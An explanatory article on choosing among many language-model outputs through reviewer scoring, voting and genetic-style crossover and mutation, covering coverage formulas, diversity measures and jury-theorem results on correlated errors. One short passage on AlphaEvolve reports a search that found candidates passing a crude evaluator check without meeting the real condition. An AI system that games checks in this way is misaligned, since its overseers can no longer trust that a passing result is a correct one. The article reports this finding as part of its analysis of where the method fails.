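# Choosing the best of many LLM outputs by reviewer voting and genetic-style selection: how it works and where it fails

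## What ensemble selection is and the steps of a run

A large language model (LLM) usually gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question. Ensemble selection makes use of this variation by having a program collect many complete answers to one task, score them with further model calls, and keep the best. In longer versions, the program uses the best answers to generate new ones, which go through the same selection. Each complete answer is a *candidate*. Each model call that scores, compares or votes on candidates is a *reviewer* (often called an "LLM judge" in the literature), and several reviewers whose judgements the program combines form a *panel*.

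The simplest version stops after a single pass. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had several models answer each query, had the same models score all the answers, and selected the answer with the highest average score. Across four datasets, including factual questions, mathematics and instruction following, this method did 6.9 percentage points better than an earlier one that picks the answer most similar to the others.

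### Why one model gives many answers

An LLM produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the input for the next draw, so a chance choice early on can affect all the text that follows. If the opening sentence of a plan happens to mention text-message reminders, the rest of the plan will probably be about reminders, whereas another draw might have led to a plan about fines.

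The first answer is thus one sample from everything the model could have written. Suppose each attempt at a certain problem has a 30% chance of being correct. In sixteen independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer, which the literature calls *coverage*, is more than 99%. But the user benefits from the extra attempts only if there is a way to find a correct answer among them, because picking one at random is still right only 30% of the time.

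### A small run

For example, a clinic might want a plan for reducing missed appointments. A program sends the clinic's request to a model sixteen times and gets sixteen proposals. These form the first *population*, the set of candidates the program holds at one time.

Three reviewers each give all sixteen proposals a mark out of ten, which makes 48 marks. The program averages the three marks for each proposal, keeps the best quarter and discards the other twelve. It then makes twelve LLM calls to refill the population. In eight of them, the prompt contains two of the four surviving proposals and a request for one plan that combines their strengths, which is called *crossover*. In the other four, the prompt contains a single survivor and a request for a revised version, which is called *mutation*. The four survivors and twelve new proposals bring the population back to sixteen. One cycle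 of scoring, selecting and producing new candidates is a *round*.

In the second round, the reviewers score all sixteen candidates from scratch, and the program again keeps four and adds twelve. In the third round, the reviewers score the final sixteen, and the program gives the clinic the top-scoring plan. The full run uses 40 candidates and 144 reviews to produce that plan, so most of the model calls go to judging.

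*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes essentially this loop as common to all systems that evolve computer programs with LLMs: store a population, select parents from it, have an LLM write new candidates from the parents, and evaluate those candidates. The settings differ between systems. The search loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) keeps the top 20% and draws parents from that group in proportion to their scores. *MultiGA* (Ng, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) takes the three best candidates as parents and pairs each with a random partner from the rest of the population, so that weaker candidates still have some chance to contribute. It runs for at most five rounds and drops any candidate that scores below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

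### Where the method came from

The loop is much older than language models. John Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) set out the genetic algorithm, in which a fixed function scores candidate solutions, the high scorers recombine, and random changes add novelty. Holland's candidates were strings of symbols. Such random changes rarely improve a paragraph of English, which long limited what these algorithms could work on.

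Voting, a simpler idea, came to language models first. In 2022, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning to a problem many times and took the most common final answer. This was more reliable than a single attempt. In 2023, Meyerson and colleagues applied crossover to text. They placed a few parent texts one after another in a prompt, and the model continued the pattern to produce the offspring. The same operator worked on sentences, equations and Python code.

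At the end of that year, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves short programs and scores each one by running it. Using around a million samples from a language model, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, evolves whole files of code and needs only thousands of samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, in which it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

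The next systems used reviewers to score the population. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) proposes scientific hypotheses, ranks them through debates between pairs rather than with a scoring program, and then refines and combines the top-ranked ones. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a similar system for biology, uses a tournament of LLM judgements because an untested hypothesis has no measurement to score it by.

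### Exact checks and reviewers' opinions

A high score in FunSearch means something different from a high score in Co-Scientist. FunSearch handles problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. For example, a few lines of code can count the points in a set and confirm that no three lie on a line. The system discards any program that crashes or gives an invalid result, so a wrong idea earns nothing, however persuasive it sounds. Test suites do the same job for ordinary software, and proof checkers such as Lean do it for mathematics. With a sound check, extra candidates cost money but can't worsen the best verified result so far.

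The clinic's plan has no such check, short of trying it out. Essays, business strategies and most research ideas also lack one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that in these cases selection raises the expected quality of the output but guarantees nothing about the particular output it delivers. Even the expected gain depends on reviewers being right more often than wrong about the candidates they review. Most known failures of ensemble selection occur in this kind of task.

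Reward models are networks that learn from human preferences or from examples of correct reasoning to output a score. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) groups them with exact tools, but a reward model can misjudge a correct answer, so for selection it belongs with the reviewers. Exact checks also have gaps, since they cover only the conditions that somebody wrote into them. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments. Some evaluators approximated a condition such as "positive everywhere" with a cruder, discrete version, and the search found candidates that passed the check without meeting the actual condition.

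*HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same runs by an LLM's comparisons and by an outside measure. The system looks for existing drugs that might treat a given cancer. It starts each round with six hypotheses, writes six more, has an LLM compare the twelve in pairs, and keeps the best six. It stops after three rounds. The researchers withheld two biological databases until the search was over. The best hypothesis improved in all 94 runs by the LLM's comparisons, but rising scores are close to automatic because a new hypothesis can enter the population only by outranking an old one. The outside measure uses laboratory data on the genes that cancer cells need to survive. On that measure, the match between drug and cancer improved in 21 of 31 cancer types.

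The finished runs clearly beat a single answer, averaging 0.171 against 0.039 on a measure of how much more the given cancer depends on the drug's target genes than cancers in general do. With simpler ways of choosing, having more candidates did not guarantee an improvement. Picking the best of fifteen candidates in one pass scored within 0.007 of a single answer, and a vote among 40 samples scored worse than a single answer.

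### Is judging easier than producing?

Ensemble selection assumes that a model can recognise a better answer than it would typically write. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the generation-verification gap, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) identifies it as the working premise of *best-of-N*, which means sampling N candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one.

There are good reasons to believe in the gap between writing and judging. Writing an answer means searching an enormous space of possible texts, while judging one means making a single decision about an existing text. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this the computational form of the gap and describes two others. In the factual form, a model recognises a fact that it cannot recall unprompted.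 In the aesthetic form, it prefers prose that it could not have written, though there is no objective measure of whether its preference is right.

Davidson and colleagues tested the factual form by training models from four families on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and with enough further training the gap usually closed. A reviewer therefore helps most with facts that a model can recognise but not yet reliably produce. When the models were retrained on changed answers, they produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct too. A reviewer in that state would approve both outdated and current candidates.

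*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to hard math problems step by step. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is encouraging, but the comparison is easy to pass. If only two steps in ten are right, a checker that rejects every step without reading it is correct 80% of the time. Davidson and colleagues subtract this sort of blind guessing from their own measure, and a fair comparison needs a similar correction.

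The assumption looks weakest where many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues formally that as correct answers become more common, producing one gets easier, but judging still requires telling a borderline right answer from a borderline wrong one. The clinic is in this position because any competent model can write a reasonable plan, but it is much harder to say which of sixteen reasonable plans will work best. The difficulty probably grows during a run, since early rounds remove the obviously weak candidates and leave the reviewers with close calls.

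*Judging Is Not Enumerating* examines tasks in which a model must list every acceptable answer. Most errors in these tasks are omissions, which reviewers tend to miss because there is nothing on the page to object to. For example, a plan can seem complete even if it leaves out patients without mobile phones.

### What a score is made of

A reviewer's score is the sum of true quality, shared bias and reviewer noise. *True quality* is how well a candidate does what the user wants, as measured by something the selection never used. For the clinic, that might be the number of missed appointments six months later. *Shared bias* is error the reviewers have in common, such as favoring long answers with tidy headings. *Reviewer noise* is random error that varies between reviews.

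Suppose a plan deserves a 6, but all three reviewers give it an extra point for neat formatting. Noise raises one score by a point and lowers another by a point, so the scores are 8, 7 and 6. The average is 7 because the noise cancels out but the extra point for formatting remains. Adding a hundred reviewers with the same taste would only make the average more reliably close to 7.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that averaging and majority voting ignore this problem because both treat reviewers as independent, and that they can even amplify the mistakes reviewers share. Their method looks for patterns across the whole table of scores and, by default, treats the strongest pattern the reviewers share as quality. That works if quality affects the panel's scores more than anything else does. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026), who both also worked on *CARE*, show why agreement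 alone cannot confirm this. In a simple model where quality and some surface feature each affect the scores, swapping the two labels leaves the pattern of scores unchanged, so collecting more scores does not help tell them apart.

Their remedy is to change only the surface of an answer, such as its formatting or length, and have the same reviewers score it again. Any change in the score beyond noise is bias. On a dataset from the review site Yelp, the plain average of eleven reviewers missed the correct rating by 1.09 points on average, and the corrected score missed it by 0.51. On SummEval, a dataset of summaries, the error fell only from 0.75 to 0.70. Some of the improvement may come from giving better reviewers more weight, so these figures are a rough guide to how much bias the panels shared. The amount evidently varies a lot from task to task.

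A program that selects on scores can use only the sum of the three parts, so some of the clinic's four surviving plans will be there because they are good, some because they suit the panel's tastes, and some because they were lucky. The lucky plans tend to lose their advantage when the reviewers mark the plans afresh in the next round. But the reviewers give the extra point for tidy headings again, and by then crossover and mutation may have copied those headings into a dozen new plans.

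## Generating candidates: how many and how different

The first step of a run limits everything that follows, because reviewers can only choose among the candidates they receive. The main choices are how many candidates to request, how much randomness to allow, whether to vary the prompt, and whether to use one model or several.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness by sharpening or flattening the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. A token that is four times as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes sixteen times as likely at 0.5, and only twice as likely at 2. The clinic's sixteen proposals would be almost identical at a temperature near zero and would stop making sense at a very high one.

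### The coverage formula

Suppose each attempt at a question has probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.05 and N = 16, coverage is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Reaching 90% takes 45 samples, and reaching 99% takes 90.

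Average coverage over many questions grows more slowly if some questions are harder than others. Suppose p is 9.9% for half the questions and 0.1% for the other half, which still averages 5%. Sixteen samples cover 81% of the first half but less than 2% of the second, for an average of 41%. Reaching 99% average coverage takes about 3,900 samples per question instead of 90, almost entirely because of the harder half.

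*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that real models' failure rate on any single maths problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over problems, the failure rate falls only as a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts cuts it by a similar proportion. This happens because there is a long tail of problems that models almost never solve.

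To estimate coverage, testers usually draw N answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. If one of twenty answers is correct, half of all groups of ten contain it, so pass@10 is 50%. This method can estimate pass@k only when k is no larger than the number of answers drawn. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that estimates for larger k require assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, however many questions the benchmark has. For example, when p = 0.01, all sixteen attempts at a question fail 85% of the time, and the results then look the same as those for an impossible question. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that even with 2,048 attempts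 per problem, unseen successes may be rare rather than impossible.

High coverage can also mean very little. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing reaches 99% coverage in sixteen tries.

### Coverage is not the final result

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the models of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one passed the tests for 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system then available fixed 43%. Sampling could also cost less. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for a total of $10.80, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But more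 samples did not always help. Pythia models solved none of the problems in a programming contest set, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

The software tests could pick out the successful fixes, but Brown and colleagues had no such check for maths word problems, so they tried majority voting and a reward model. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of a small Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.4%, but even the selection method that gained the most improved in accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

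Selection from a fixed pool can succeed only if the pool contains a correct answer, so the success rate is coverage multiplied by the chance of picking a correct answer when there is one. In the Llama example, that chance fell from 49% to 42%. The extra correct answers were mostly rare ones among thousands of wrong ones. In the clinic example, if none of the sixteen proposals mentions transport to appointments, reviewing can't add it, though crossover or mutation might.

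The gap persists in newer work. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage on a set of hard problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but accuracy after selection with a trained verifier stayed at about 38%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) examines the task of finding the right point to click on a screen. Perfect selection among eight samples would have raised accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points over the model's single most likely answer. Choosing the point closest to the others changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points, because the correct point often appeared only once or twice.

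The model that gives the best single answers may not be the best source of candidates. Training on reasoning problems often raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers coverage, the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) calls this coverage shrinkage. The training concentrates probability on a few ways of reasoning, which helps when they work but leaves fewer alternatives when they don't. In *ReCo* (2026), a Llama model trained with a common reinforcement-learning method scored well below its starting model on all five maths benchmarks when both had many attempts. A fair comparison between candidate models therefore uses the same number of samples as the planned run.

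### Why sixteen samples are not sixteen ideas

Answers to one question from one model share that model's tendencies, so the raw number of candidates overstates how varied they are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compares this with cluster sampling in surveys, where a pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten strangers. The coverage formula already accounts for these tendencies through p, which may be close to zero for an unusual idea.

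In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' responses to open-ended requests are. They took 100 real user queries with no single right answer and drew 50 responses to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction and values near 0 mean the texts have little in common. At temperature 1, one model's responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching models helped only somewhat, since responses from different models still had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

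These figures overstate the problem, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the original responses and found that even answers expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of such pairs passing 0.8. Same-prompt pairs overall passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the original figures suggest. Nobody has yet measured how similar human answers to these queries would be.

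Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. A batch of sixteen draws from that mixture would contain about fourteen river metaphors on average, and one batch in thirteen would contain only river metaphors. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this is close to a worst case. A run could still reach the less common images by sampling more or by changing the prompt.

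### Measuring variety

For questions with short answers, it is enough to count the distinct answers. For longer texts, one option is the average distance between embeddings. Another is the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different candidates would be as varied as the actual set. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n candidates and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of that table, λ₁ to λₙ, show how the variation is spread over independent directions, and they add up to 1. The score is then:

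Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score of sixteen plans ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 16, if they have nothing in common. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 2.7, and at 0.7, roughly the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, it is still only 3.9. A low score therefore does not prove that the candidates repeat one another. The score is more useful for comparing two sets of answers to the same request.

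Embedding measures can also rise without new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of spread from 13.8 to 44.8. When a language model labelled the idea in each response, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, though the most common idea's share of the responses that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 35%. For the clinic, it is probably safer to put the differences into the prompts, by asking for one plan based on transport, another on opening hours and another on reminders.

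### Groups that discuss before they write

Another way to seek variety is to have several model agents discuss the task before one of them writes a candidate. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In most experiments, three DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed a topic and then produced one proposal. Each setting had 50 separate discussions per topic. Five doctoral students compared sets of proposals by eye, and their majority agreed with the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, in 87% of cases.

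Fifty proposals on one topic typically had a Vendi score of about 3. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the average only from 3.09 to 3.32. The agents' roles mattered more. With all topics pooled, groups of "first-year PhD students" scored 8.08, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. In transcripts of groups with an appointed leader, the other agents mostly opened by agreeing and stayed within the direction the leader had set.

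How the score is calculated affects some of these comparisons. Groups with a leader scored higher than groups without assigned roles when all topics were pooled (6.93 to 5.57), but lower when each topic was scored separately (2.29 to 3.09). The pooled score also counts differences between topics, which don't help someone who wants varied answers to one question.

Chen and colleagues conclude that discussion narrows the ideas and recommend that agents write independently first. Their evidence for this recommendation is mixed. With GPT-5.1, groups that began by writing separately scored 2.53, against 1.66 for ordinary discussion, but groups in which every agent read the full conversation from the start scored 2.82. Raising the temperature did not consistently help either, as groups without roles scored 3.39 at 0.3, 3.09 at 0.7 and 3.45 at 1.0.

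### Starting from several models

When one model keeps returning to the same ideas, one option is to add other models. Chen and colleagues gave the three "students" different models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and the average score over 20 topics rose from 2.75 to 3.40. In a smaller test on five topics, the same change brought no gain for the students but a large one for the experts, from 2.20 to 2.94.

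Ng and colleagues used MultiGA, the genetic algorithm described earlier, to test whether such a mixture leads to better final answers. They filled the first population with answers from five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 and Phi-4 Mini. A sixth model, Qwen3, did all the scoring and crossover. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with every starting answer from a single model. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

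| Source of the first population | Database queries | Meeting plans | Science questions | Social-bias questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 70.5% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5 only | 58.5% | 95.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 only | 63.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 only | 47.5% | 32.0% | 69.6% | 96.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini only | 16.5% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 92.3% |

The mixture came first on two tasks and second on the other two, while the best single model changed from task to task. Mixing models therefore seems a good way to avoid a bad choice when nobody knows which model suits the task. Where one model is already much stronger, as GPT-5 was at planning meetings, weaker models take up places in the population that it could have filled. The method also uses many tokens, about 157,000 per database question for the five-model version, compared with under 7,000 for GPT-5 answering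 once with worked examples.

A more serious limit is that MultiGA's scoring first compares candidates with the known correct answer. Any match gets a perfect score, which ends the search. The results are therefore closer to coverage than to what a panel could achieve without the answer key, and coverage is where a mixture of models has its clearest advantage. The science questions also had only four options each, which makes a match easier.

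### Variety against quality

More variety does not always lead to a better final result. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared many search programs on five tasks with exact scores, such as packing circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. Candidates generated independently were more varied than candidates generated one after another from earlier results. But making the programs reject new candidates that resembled existing ones generally increased variety without usually improving the best score. The quality of the first fifteen candidates predicted a run's final result better than variety did.

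One approach is to spend part of the budget on independent samples, keep the fifteen best after removing near-duplicates, and start a sequential search from those. With the same total budget, this beat independent sampling alone and sequential search alone. Starting three established systems from the best early candidate improved their results by 2% to 21%. Stricter filtering for variety let in weaker candidates and led to worse results.

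The clinic could copy the first part of this method by drawing forty proposals, removing near-duplicates and starting with the best sixteen. But Sakarvadia and colleagues could identify good early candidates with an exact score, while the clinic would have to rely on its reviewers. If the reviewers underrated an unusual plan, a strict early cut could remove it.

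## Voting and the theory of collective judgement

Once a run has its candidates, the program has to combine many fallible judgements into one decision. The simplest way is a vote. Sometimes each candidate's answer counts as a vote. For example, if a run makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem, the program takes the most common final number. In other runs the reviewers vote, perhaps on whether plan A would prevent more missed appointments than plan B. The same theory, which is much older than computers, covers both cases.

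### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, lists its assumptions: every voter picks one of the two answers, all voters have the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the voters decide independently. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is:

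P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. With five voters at p = 0.7, the chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for one voter. With 25 voters, the majority is right 98% of the time.

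Under the theorem, accuracy rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 100%. To see why it rises, suppose two more people join an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both newcomers choose the other one. A one-vote lead for the wrong answer is less likely than one for the right answer, by a ratio of (1 − p) to p. But the newcomers overturn a wrong lead with probability p², and a right one with probability (1 − p)². Multiplying the two ratios shows that a change from wrong to right is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the reverse, or 7 to 3 at p = 0.7. Accuracy approaches 100% because the share of correct votes gets close to p as the group grows, and p is a majority whenever it is above one half.

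When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.3, a majority of five voters is right 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single voter. At p = 0.4, five voters are right 32% of the time and 25 voters 15% of the time. At exactly one half, the majority is right half the time, regardless of the number of voters.

When p is just above one half, the theorem holds but requires many votes. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) calculates that at p = 0.55, bringing the error down to one in a thousand takes about 950 votes, or about 1,400 by a cautious bound. Aksu compares this with a checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes five such checks is right 99.9% of the time, and finding one takes a few dozen calls. This calculation assumes that the five checks make unrelated mistakes, which is just as demanding as assuming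 the same of voters.

### Several options, unequal voters and abstention

Most questions have more than two possible answers. The program can then take the answer with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them (a plurality). Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to this case in 2001, showing that the correct answer only has to be more likely than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. One attempt is usually wrong, but a vote among 100 attempts is right about 97% of the time.

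*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a version of this result for language models. In its bound, the number of votes needed depends on the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, and halving that lead roughly quadruples the number. Plurality voting therefore works best when mistakes are spread over many different answers, as arithmetic errors often are. If all the mistaken attempts give the same wrong answer, the correct answer again needs more than half of the votes.

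Voters also differ in skill. If the program knows how accurate each voter is, it can weight the votes. For two options, the best weight is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Weighting each vote by the natural logarithm of the odds that the reviewer is right follows from Bayes' rule, under which independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker reviewers to outvote the stronger one. A reviewer who is right 50% of the time gets no weight. One who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so that reviewer's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

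Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that when voters are independent, a vote with ideal weights is at least as accurate on average as any other way of combining the votes. If all voters are equally accurate, this rule reduces to a simple majority. In their simulation of four voters with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, an equal vote was right 85% of the time, worse than following the best voter alone. The ideal weights raised this to 91%, only slightly better than the best voter.

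In practice the accuracies are usually unknown. Ai and colleagues estimated them from how often models agreed with one another, without using the correct answers. With four strong models, the weighted vote beat a simple majority by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on three datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best single model still did better than the weighted vote, at 91.0% against 90.4%. The estimate can also overrate a model that shares a popular mistake, because that model agrees with the others.

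When some past answers are known, a program can learn the weights from them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. He fitted weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that resolved after every model's training data ended. The learned combinations had smaller errors than simple averages or any single model. A plain weighted sum did about as well as a neural network, which suggests that the benefit came from the choice of weights. The models were still much less accurate than the market itself.

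Another option is to let weak voters abstain. Karge's 2026 theorem covers voters who first answer practice questions and learn after each one whether they were right. Each voter updates an estimate of its own reliability and votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that it is better than a coin toss. Karge proves that the group's accuracy still approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that voters' average chance of being right stays above one half by a fixed margin and that competent voters always have some minimum chance of taking part.

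In his simulations, half of the voters were right 35% of the time and the other half 75%, for an average of 55%. Suppose people vote only if they think they are probably right more than half the time. After 19 practice questions, about 99% of the good voters would vote but only 9% of the poor ones, so the average accuracy of those voting would be about 72%. Groups with this filter did better than groups in which everybody voted, but a very strict filter removed too many good voters and made the result worse.

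Nobody has yet tested this scheme on language models, and it needs practice questions with known answers. Models' stated confidence is not a good substitute for those questions. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models and found that stated confidence followed agreement with other answers about as closely as it followed correctness.

### When voters share their mistakes

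All these results assume that voters make mistakes independently. This assumption fails for language models because some questions are misleading. A question that misleads one attempt will probably mislead the next, and often other models too.

Aksu handles this by putting everything the voters have in common, such as the wording of the question or gaps in their training data, into a single shared factor. Once this factor is fixed, the remaining differences between votes are independent, and each voter has some probability of being right in those circumstances. The jury theorem then applies to each question separately. With unlimited votes, the group always gets a question right if its voters are right more often than not, and always gets it wrong if they are wrong more often than not. The result is:

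error with unlimited votes = share of questions on which the typical voter is wrong more often than right

The table applies this to three sets of two-option questions, each containing some easier and some harder ones.

| Mix of questions | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at p = 0.8, 10% at p = 0.3 | 75% | 83% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% at p = 0.9, 40% at p = 0.4 | 70% | 72% | 72% | 66% | 60% |
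| 50% at p = 0.9, 50% at p = 0.6 | 75% | 81% | 84% | 92% | 100% |

In the top row, voting clearly helps, but accuracy stops rising at 90% because most voters get the remaining tenth of the questions wrong. In the middle row, a few votes help a little but many votes do harm, because a single voter sometimes gets a hard question right by luck and a large vote removes that chance. The bottom row starts from the same 75% as the top row but rises to 100%, because voters are right more than half the time even on its harder questions. The average accuracy of the voters is therefore not enough to predict the effect of voting.

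Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall in GPT-3.5, on multiple-choice versions of tests that included high-school physics and common misconceptions. More votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones. For a mix of two kinds of question, they derived the best number of votes. If a share a of the questions have p₁ above one half and the rest have p₂ below it, the best number is roughly:

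N = 2 ln[(a / (1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the middle row of the table, the formula gives 3.65, and the nearest odd number, three, is indeed the best. To use it, a tester needs a small set of questions with known answers.

The problem persists in models newer and better than GPT-3.5. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

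The paper attributes the poor result of the vote to shared errors, but unequal skill could explain part of it. In the simulation by Ai and colleagues, independent voters with equal votes also did worse than the best voter. The 98.4% also makes the group look better than it is, since some of 15 models will pick the right option by luck. The 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 answers per question from each of five models. On 100 yes-or-no questions about facts, majority voting raised one model's accuracy by 6 points and another's by 2, and did not change the other three. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the models' individual answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, and voting did not help. The question sets are small, but the results fit the jury theorem, which predicts that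 voting won't help when voters are right less than half the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that voting can't reliably raise truthfulness without an outside check.

One cause of such errors is a bias towards well-known options. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) kept questions and correct answers fixed and varied how well known the wrong options were, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Models favoured the well-known options, which lowered their accuracy because most of the correct answers were obscure. Reviewers that share this bias will tend to fail on the same questions. Using different models helps less than expected, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

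### What a vote on final answers returns

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a plurality vote on the candidates' final answers. Before counting, the program puts the answers into a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. The vote can beat the model's single most probable solution because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, making it the most likely answer overall even if none of them is the most probable solution.

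A vote of this kind measures which answer the model gives most often. More samples make the measurement more precise, but they don't change what the model tends to answer. Raising the temperature rarely does either, and when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Extra samples do produce more correct answers, as in the Llama example from the previous section, but the vote still picks a wrong answer if it appears more often than the correct one.

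Strong agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the vote counts can look much the same whether the most common answer is right or wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. When the most common answer was wrong, 65% to 87% of the wrong responses gave that same answer, depending on the model. On problems from AIME, a harder contest, the range was 20% to 63%.

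Voting on answers also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, multiple-choice options or short names. The clinic's sixteen plans cannot be matched this way because no two are identical, so each would receive one vote. The clinic could vote on a narrower question, such as whether transport, opening hours or reminders should come first, but this would not settle which plan to use. Reviewers would have to score or compare the full texts to choose a plan.

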